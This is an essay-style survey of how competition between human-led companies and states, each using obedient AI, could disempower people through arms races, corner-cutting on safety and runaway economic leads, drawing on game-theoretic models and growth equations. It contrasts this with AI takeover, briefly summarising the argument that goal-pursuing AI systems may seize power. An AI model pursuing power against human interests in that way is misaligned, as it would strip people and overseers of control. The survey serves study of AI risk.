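# Competition for resources and power as a route to human disempowerment by AI, even when humans are in charge

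## The claim, its terms and its premises

Competition for resources and power is one of several proposed routes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to human disempowerment, in which people lose power over their own lives or the direction of society. Most writing about that danger concerns AI systems that escape human control. Proponents of the competition argument suppose that every AI system obeys its owner. They worry about what companies and states would do with obedient systems to compete with rivals, and what resources and power would be left for everyone else.

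Suppose two companies sell the same services worldwide, and each runs largely on obedient AI, meaning AI that does what its owner or operator intends, regardless of the effect on others. Both directors are decent people who would like to keep their human staff, have a person check any large decision, and spend part of the profit on the towns where their data centres stand. But each knows that the other could spend that money on more computer chips and drop the checks, and that the company that does so first may take the other's customers. So each buys the chips and drops the checks sooner than she would like. Two governments competing for military strength would face the same pressure.

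Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, assign numbers to such a case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) If both rivals hold back, each receives 3 units of benefit. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other 0. If both race, each receives 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, so both race and receive 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to show how advocates of racing see the situation, and then argue that these advocates are mistaken.

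Such a rivalry could end badly in two ways, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. One company may pull so far ahead that nobody can check it, and everyone outside it then lives on terms its director sets. Or the two companies may keep matching each other until both directors run organisations that they no longer understand, that they can't slow down without falling behind, and that do little for human beings.

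That last point separates the claim from the better-known worry about AI takeover. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. The usual argument he reports for expecting a takeover is that some systems will pursue goals, that power helps with nearly any goal, and that engineers do not yet know how to give a system goals that respect human beings. The argument from competition does not need the last of these premises. Bales also mentions, but sets aside, two other routes to disempowerment. A group of humans might use AI to seize power for themselves, or the spread of AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand and shape what happens. These closely resemble the two bad outcomes of the rivalry between the companies.

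Other authors make a similar distinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of catastrophic risks has separate entries for takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI that does what its users intend, and a gradual transfer of power to such AI under competitive pressure. They add that these risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise distinguish the danger of losing control over AI in a race between the United States and China from the dangers of being overtaken by a rival and of war. A technique that made every AI system perfectly obedient would therefore deal with the risk of takeover but leave the rivalry between the two companies unchanged.

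### Three senses of disempowerment

"Disempowerment" covers several losses, and Bales separates three of them. He starts from two notions of power. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions.

Power over someone does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. He calls illegitimate power over someone *domination*. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. On this account, a governor dominates residents if obedient police drones could force any of them out of their homes on the governor's orders and no court could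 object, even if the governor has never used the drones. Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit the view that the ability alone is enough, and he distinguishes this potential domination from active domination, in which the holder uses the power.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of power-to, especially the capacity to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming social ties and finding something worth doing. Suppose that AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity for their data centres until nearby households cannot afford rent or heating. These households have lost a great deal of power, even though nobody has given them an order.

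The third sense, *disenfranchisement*, concerns humanity as a whole. Humans are disenfranchised to the extent that they lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales gives the example of a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources, live well and run their own lives, but have no say in most of what happens because AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there.

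A dictator whose AI systems policed every country and carried out his wishes exactly would dominate billions of people, and might incapacitate them too if he took what they live on. He would not have disenfranchised humanity, because Bales defines disenfranchisement as excluding any human influence, including rule by "the dictatorial whims of a single human". Everyone else would have lost their say over the direction of society, which is disempowerment by any ordinary standard, but the species would not have, because one human would still decide where civilisation goes. The senses need separating because an argument that ends with this dictator reaches a different conclusion from one that ends with nobody in charge, and evidence for one need not support the other.

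Bales also points out that one party can gain power without anyone else losing it. Domination is an exception, because one party's position just is the other's loss. But power-to can grow for one party without shrinking for others. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and leaves other people healthier and more capable, and somebody who invents a better way of mining may add to everyone's stock of metal. Resources are a clear case of power-to, so a company that gathers them deprives others only under further conditions, for instance when it takes them by force or when the easily acquired stock is limited. Bales makes the point about AI systems that acquire power for themselves, but it applies just as well to a human-led company that acquires power through AI. The argument therefore needs more premises to show that people lose power when rivals gather resources.

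### Control, leads and world orders

The two directors at the start kept their jobs, and their AI systems never refused an instruction, but the directors lost effective control and kept only nominal control. Humans have nominal control when they hold the formal authority to direct an AI system or an organisation that runs on AI. They have effective control when they can understand, change and stop what is done without suffering losses they cannot bear. A director may own every share in her company and still lack effective control, because she cannot follow ten million pricing decisions a day, or because halting them would bankrupt the company within a month. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines company boards that cannot tell whether their own automated firms serve humanity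 or merely appease it. An AI system's obedience is not enough to give humans effective control, since the system can only obey instructions that somebody is in a position to give.

Other terms describe the relative positions of rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (*Superintelligence*, 2014, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). A state could hold such an advantage without using it. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a state that did use it could forcibly stop every other AI programme, leaving its rivals no way to catch up.

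If the leader goes that far, the result may be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could threaten. Bostrom even counts a self-enforcing moral code that everyone follows. A singleton can also contain a great variety of independent people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

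In a multipolar scenario, by contrast, several rivals hold advanced AI and none dominates. Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, or at least nobody has used one. The two companies remain in a multipolar scenario unless one of them wins.

### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument are more than twenty years old. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) examined how evolutionary competition might lead a civilisation to outcomes that nobody in it would want. His note on the singleton, which grew out of informal remarks from 2002 and was published in 2006, presented a single world order as one way to prevent this. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, brought the idea to a much wider audience. It describes competitions in which people can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice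 prosper and the others disappear, until everyone is in about the same relative position as before but worse off in absolute terms. Critch brought this line of thought into technical research on AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argued that methods which let a single party oversee its AI are unlikely to be enough on their own, and that shared oversight by diverse parties could weaken the incentive to enter unsafe races. Critch then published a post on research priorities in November 2020 and his stories of multipolar failure in March 2021.

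### The premises and the two branches

None of these authors sets the argument out in quite the following form, but it can be reconstructed from five premises.

1. Rivals gain by having more resources than each other.
2. AI makes leads in resources grow or last.
3. Keeping up requires leaders to hand decisions to AI and to cut what serves people.
4. Human leaders cannot opt out alone.
5. No agreement stops the process.

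"Resources" in the first premise means money, land, energy, factories, computing power and anything else useful for many different aims. The premise is about how much an actor has relative to its rivals. A company can double its computing power and still lose its market to a rival that has tripled its own. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same point about military strength, where advantage is "necessarily relative". The premise does not require anyone to want to dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an international system without a central authority, in which threats can emerge unexpectedly and help from others is uncertain. States in this system rely on their own strength and try to preserve their power relative to others because they want to be safe, a motive that applies even to leaders with no ambitions abroad.

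The second premise is specific to AI. Bales describes two feedback loops that might speed up progress: AI tools help engineers build better AI, and profits from AI pay for research that leads to more profitable AI. He is writing about progress in general, so the second premise also requires that the loops work mainly for whoever is already ahead. The premise would be false if AI spread gradually through many economies, as new technology did in the Industrial Revolution. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that the leading state would then not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

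Premise 3 has two parts. The first is about decisions. Human review takes time, so a director who insists on it will act later than a rival who does not. The second is about spending that benefits people without helping the organisation to keep up, such as wages, public services and safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume some of this second part when they write that racing involves a willingness to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage. Either part can hold without the other, since a company could in principle automate every decision and still pay generous pensions, or keep humans in every post and treat them badly.

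The fourth premise is that one leader who stops alone does not stop the race. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a rival that holds back while the other races gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had. Critch compares processes of this kind to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going, and the stray will usually hurry to rejoin them. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping a single friend away from the restaurant.

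The fifth premise rules out changing the whole group's mind. It requires only that treaties, laws and private bargains come too late or fail to hold, even if agreement is possible in principle. The result is a coordination failure, in which rivals end up with an outcome they all like less than one they could have reached by agreement. In the example, each gets 2 when each could have had 3.

The argument has two branches, depending on whether anyone wins. In the first, a human-led group gets so far ahead that the others can no longer catch up or restrain it. This branch needs premises 1, 2 and 5. The rivals must have reason to seek a lead, the lead must grow or last, and no agreement may interrupt its growth. Premise 3 is unnecessary, since the winning group could make every decision itself and still provide well for its own members. Premise 4 helps to explain why the losers kept competing,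 but if one had dropped out early, the winner would only have won sooner. Whether everyone else is disempowered depends on the sense of the term. If domination includes the mere ability to coerce, then even a kind winner dominates the world once it becomes unstoppable, at least if nothing has made its power legitimate. Active domination, or incapacitation, requires a further claim about what the winner does with its position. Humanity as a whole is not disenfranchised on this branch as long as the winners keep effective control of their AI.

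In the second branch nobody wins, and the rivalry makes every leader give up what serves people. This branch depends on premises 1, 3, 4 and 5, but needs only a weak form of premise 2, that falling behind hurts enough to frighten a leader who is thinking of stopping. If leads were permanent, one rival would eventually win and the second branch would become the first. Leaders lose power along with everyone else, keeping nominal control of organisations they can no longer effectively direct, so the branch can end in disenfranchisement in the strict sense. Bales acknowledges a similar possibility in his footnotes, that many AI systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity although none of them aimed to. He leaves it aside because modelling it would take a separate paper.

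So rejecting premise 2 in its strong form answers only the first branch, and rejecting premise 3 answers only the second. Premises 1 and 5 support both branches, and a good enough agreement would stop either.

The branches can also combine. A group might win the race after handing most of its decisions to AI, and so control the whole world in name but very little of it in practice. This outcome requires every premise except the fourth, which again matters only for explaining why the other groups did not stop.

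In his note, Bostrom describes the singleton as both a danger and a remedy. He thinks a singleton could solve problems such as arms races, or one state or elite group using a decisive technological advantage to take enormous amounts of resources. He observes that such a group might itself become a singleton, but that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equitably.

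## Why rivals led by humans try to get ahead of each other

Agents with very different final goals tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. This tendency is called *instrumental convergence*. A company that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to sell advertising can both use more money, computing power and skilled staff. A government that hopes to protect a national religion and one that hopes to raise incomes both need tax revenue, energy and an army. Steve Omohundro made the argument about AI in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*.

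The reasoning applies to any agent that pursues aims over a long period and looks for effective means, including companies and governments. It applies to them less strictly, though, because organisations consist of people who disagree, laws limit what they may do, and shareholders may prefer dividends to growth. Some aims also require only limited resources, so a charity that runs one village clinic has no use for more than the clinic needs. More importantly, Premise 1 requires a company to have a reason to want more than its rival has, and instrumental convergence only gives it a reason to want more than it has now.

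### How a rival's gain turns into a loss

Suppose a trade agreement would bring one country $10 billion a year and its neighbour $4 billion. Both would end up richer, but international relations scholars have long argued about whether the neighbour would sign. Liberal scholars expect states to care about absolute gains, meaning increases in what they have themselves. Realists expect states to care about relative gains, so they expect the neighbour to worry about gaining $6 billion less than the other country.

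Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced this disagreement to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier scholars had traced it to different assumptions about what states want. A state that cares only about what it has may still fear a neighbour's larger gain if the neighbour can spend the difference on weapons and later use them to take territory. The state's relative loss would then become an absolute one. If the neighbour would lose more than it gained by fighting, it can't use its advantage in this way, and the two can cooperate more easily. On this account, a state's concern for relative gains depends on the danger it faces.

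The prisoner's dilemma between the two companies helps show why force matters so much. Each cell in this table lists A's benefit first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both rivals race if they play only once, but they may do better if they play repeatedly. Suppose they agree to a truce in which each holds back as long as the other does, and races in every later round if the other breaks it. A company that breaks the truce gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it will keep the truce if it values the next round more than half as much as the present one.

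But suppose a company that races alone destroys its rival and gets 4 in every round from then on. Keeping the truce yields only 3 per round, so restraint is not worthwhile however patient the company is. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects on this ground to standard uses of the game in international relations, arguing that the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate the other. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and the threat of later retaliation does not help because the victim would be dead.

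### Promises that a future leader cannot make

A state may also have reason to act before its rival pulls ahead. Fearon models two states that divide a prize in every period, while one (the rising state) grows stronger relative to the other (the declining state). As an illustration, if the prize is worth 1 each year and both states value next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's, the whole prize forever is worth 10. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the whole prize forever.

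If the declining state fights now, it expects 70% of 10, minus 1 for the losses of war, or 6. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rising state can push its demands until the declining state is only just willing to accept them. A war would then give the declining state an expected 20% of 10, minus 1, so it can expect a future worth only 1, or 0.9 discounted to today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, compared with 6 for fighting now.

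One bargain would suit both states better than war. If the declining state kept 65% of the prize for ever, it would have 6.5, and the rising state would have 3.5, more than the 3 it could expect from a war before counting its costs. But the rising state has no way to bind itself to this split, and both sides already know that next year it will be able to demand far more than 35%. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it does not expect to be attacked. This can happen when neither state misjudges the other's strength or motives and neither is greedy for conquest.

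A leading state with obedient AI might never need to use force to disempower the states that fell behind, because it could set the terms on which they live. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is one historian's reading of one continent, but it suggests that fear of decline has led governments to take enormous risks. A government willing to go to war to avoid falling behind would presumably also build data centres for the same reason.

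Powell (2006) later found that several kinds of commitment problem share this mechanism, in which large and rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. The mechanism is therefore strongest if AI changes the balance of power quickly and much weaker if AI spreads slowly. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to advanced AI and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war over it.

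In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux objects that a rising state can avoid this problem by reducing its own future strength, for instance by accepting a demilitarised zone or abandoning an armament programme. In his model, in which both states know all the relevant facts, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over the sources of their power. On this account, a war caused by a shift in power means that such negotiation was impossible or too costly. For AI, the sources of power include chips and data centres, so a leading state could in principle offer to limit them. Its rivals would then need a way to check those limits, rather than having to rely on a promise.

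Even states that cooperate may have to keep competing to some extent. Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Because they expect to keep dealing with each other, each can threaten to answer a build-up with one of its own, which keeps arms below the level of an unrestrained race. But the threat cannot bring arms down to zero, because if both states were almost unarmed, one could conquer the other with a modest build-up, and the loser could no longer carry out its threat.

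Companies within one country have less to fear from each other because the law protects them. A court can enforce a contract, and a company that sends armed men into a competitor's data centre will lose more than it gains. But a company can still use its lead to ruin a rival legally, by outbidding it for chips, hiring away its engineers or selling below cost until the rival goes bankrupt and can't retaliate. So premise 1 holds for companies to the extent that a rival's lead threatens their survival. Two firms with loyal customers in separate markets have little to fear from each other's growth. Companies based in rival states may have no court with authority over both, and their governments may see a company's lead as their own.

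### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of a race to develop AI. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

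The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. The AI works as planned with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which measures how much relative position matters to the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

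The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that a little corner-cutting doesn't change who wins, but when it is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. So more teams and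 more enmity lower the safety teams choose, and a greater role for skill raises it.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives a safety level of 2/2 = 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability *x* chooses safety *x*/2, because a weak team can win only by taking risks. The stronger team still wins, but sometimes even the stronger team is weak. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is 33%.

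If every team knows every capability, the risk rises to 42%. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and wants to set its safety at 0.7. Its rival could then win by setting its own safety just under 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30% chance of success to losing and getting nothing. The leader must therefore cut its safety to 0.4, so that the rival would need safety below zero to win. A smaller lead would force the leader to cut its safety further.

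The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the world is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

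The model assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that losing to an enemy is bad, so it does not prove that rivals want to get ahead. It shows how much safety rivals might give up under those assumptions, even when they know the danger and would suffer from it themselves. The risk of disaster also restrains the teams in the model. If AI is obedient, "safety" has to stand for something else that takes time, such as human review of important decisions. A company that drops human review and wins still has a working product, so it loses less than a team that risks a catastrophe. Rivals would therefore take fewer precautions than Armstrong and colleagues calculate.

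### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and this risk never falls as the gap widens. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, less strongly, with its rival's.

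Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that the safety threshold rises at half of their top speed. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so if the risk above the threshold is constant, the two firms do better by pacing together once that risk exceeds 5% a year. But the firms may not do what is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and the firms can settle into either in between. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but even progress close to the firms' top speed doesn't rule out a race.

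The newer result about information is nearly the reverse of the one from 2013. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so has more to gain from breaking a truce. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once and can use what they know to decide how many corners to cut. The newer model lets firms respond to each other, so they can also use what they know to detect a rival who speeds up. Companies and governments make decisions about AI repeatedly, which is a reason to give the newer result more weight.

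The effect of the number of competitors has held up somewhat better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The paper's own analysis separates three sources of the incentive to race: competing with rivals, discounting the future, and exposing others to danger. Premise 1 covers only the first. A company with no competitors might still move too fast, because outsiders would bear much of the harm.

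### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

The models so far rest on the assumption that winning is worth something. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, challenges this for a race between states to build superintelligence, where winning should matter most. Advocates of such a race assume that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating.

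If superintelligence would let one state overpower another despite the other's nuclear weapons, the threatened state has reason to attack the first state's project before it succeeds. The first state might hope to prevent this through secrecy, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. The state therefore faces a dilemma over security, because its lead disappears if the rival's spies can steal the research, but the rival may have no way to stop the project except force if they can't.

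A state that avoids war must still keep control of the AI it builds. To give the state a decisive advantage, the AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to respond, which would also leave engineers little time to develop ways to control it. Finally, a state that kept control would have given a handful of people overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it in the United States.

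Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the earlier table produces such a game.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to race, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

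Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back brings A 4*p* on average. Racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* is greater than two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure that its rival will hold back would still race, even though both governments prefer peace.

The worse a race would be, the less a state needs to trust its rival for holding back to make sense. Katzke and Futerman's example gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0 (reading their printed table with the column player's payoff first). With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that treaty inspections therefore would not have to be perfect.

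*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the trust dilemma is only one of four possibilities. In its model, a state accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and none if it pauses. The result depends on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how certain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. If both sides fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. Under other conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Racing can also be the only stable outcome, which is most likely when the rivals are almost level.

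A rough calculation shows why a state might race despite the danger. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and a state that races alone is almost certain to win. If a safe victory is worth 1, pausing is worth 0.5 to each state when both pause, because each has an even chance of winning safely. A state that races alone has an 85% chance of a safe victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone therefore has the higher expected value unless a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A government could believe that a race might ruin everyone and still judge that outcome to be less bad than this.

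Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a pause is limited but growing, because expert statements and opinion polls suggest that people are taking the danger more seriously. However, governments act on their own estimates of the danger, and giving up a lead is a far greater sacrifice than signing an open letter.

Fearon's work on war raises a different doubt about Katzke and Futerman's model. He considers the stag hunt as an explanation of war and thinks communication would seem to solve it easily, at least between two states. If the AI race is a stag hunt, as they argue, then a few frank conversations and some inspection should do much to stop it. If the race continued anyway, that would suggest that some leaders do not believe in the dangers, or that they would still rather win than have both sides hold back.

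Assuming that AI is obedient also weakens the case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, because loss of control is no longer a risk. The concentration of power at home remains a danger to most citizens, but it may not deter the few people who would hold that power, and some of them might welcome it. War is then the main danger that the leaders themselves would want to avoid.

Katzke and Futerman also limit their claim to superintelligence. They say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to build superintelligence, and they expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail because AI's civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart. Two states could therefore agree never to build superintelligence and still compete for chips, energy, factories and markets, which is all that Premise 1 requires.

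### How talk of a race can help to create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Leaders who believe they are in a race may cut back on safety and treat possible partners as enemies, and their rivals may respond in kind. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American claims that China was racing to build superintelligence went well beyond the evidence.

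Such claims have reached official documents. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. There is some evidence of Chinese ambitions too. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to a roadmap towards superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, with investments of more than $53 billion. But a company's investment plan does not establish what the Chinese government intends.

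The harm such talk can do depends on which game the rivals are playing. In the stag hunt above, a government that is 70% sure of its rival's restraint holds back. If a year of speeches about the race lowers its confidence to 60%, it races, even if the technology and the prize stay the same, and its rival then has good reason to race as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so more careful language would help only if it changed what the rivals stand to gain or lose.

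## Whether an early lead can grow into a monopoly

Winning a race brings little lasting power if the losers catch up a few months later. Premise 2 is that they won't, because AI makes leads in resources grow or last. Ordinary economic growth does not by itself widen a leader's relative lead. In recent history economies have grown exponentially, meaning by roughly the same percentage every year. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 2% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. A leader can outgrow everyone else only if its economy keeps growing by a higher percentage than theirs.

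### Growth that speeds up

AI could produce such a pattern by letting companies build workers as well as machines. A company today can reinvest its profits in machines, but it cannot increase the number of people in the world. Each extra machine tends to add less than the one before, because fewer workers are available to use it. If AI and robots could do every job, twice as many machines with twice as many artificial workers would make about twice as much, so the returns to reinvestment would not shrink. A larger economy could also run more artificial researchers, whose discoveries would make all the other workers more productive. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, which economists call superexponential growth.

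Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, asked where this could lead in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and his conclusions lightly held. His starting point is a simple equation for a country's output at time *t*:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's initial output, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The country's growth rate equals *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

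Suppose the world has two blocs that do not trade with or learn from each other. One produces 60 units a year and the other 40, and *k* is 0.001 a year for each unit of output, so the larger bloc initially grows 6% a year and the smaller 4%.

| Years from the start | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
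| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the very end. Shortly before the seventeenth year, the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output, so the equation can describe an economy only until physical limits slow growth.

The two blocs follow the same path, with the smaller one 8⅓ years behind. That delay never changes, but the larger bloc gets more done each year, so the same delay means a growing gap in output. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large as its rival and produces over 99% of their combined output.

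The result therefore depends on growth far faster than any large economy has ever achieved. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He finds it plausible that technology could eventually let output double within weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. He also assumes that AI automates physical work as well as office work. If some essential job still needed a person, the supply of people would limit the whole economy.

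The smaller bloc in the illustration nearly triples its output while its share falls from 40% to 2%, so its people could be much better off than before. They lose power only if the larger bloc can use its share against them. Davidson sets military questions aside, but a country with 99% of world output would still have to take a poor neighbour's nuclear weapons into account unless it had technology that could disable them.

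### Trade and supply chains

Davidson accepts that trade between countries changes the calculation, because countries that trade freely grow as one combined economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow without trading, the countries that produce the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. With the same *k* as before, the American share would fall below 5% within 12 years.

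Davidson also does not think the United States could escape this by bargaining with each country separately. Its share would shrink towards nothing if the talks failed, so it would be poorly placed to demand better terms, and a deal that keeps everyone's share constant would look fair to most of the parties. He concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

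Davidson thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72% of the total, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92% of world output to others. A coalition would need less relative growth, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

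No country can make everything it needs, however. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other specialised suppliers in different countries, so a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what those suppliers know. Davidson is unconvinced by this objection. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. If output were doubling every year or faster, the country would soon make up the loss.

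That reply holds only if the damage would be roughly equal on both sides. A break could hurt the leader far more than its rivals if they held the chip machines and the leader held only the software. A government would also have to accept a real loss now for dominance later.

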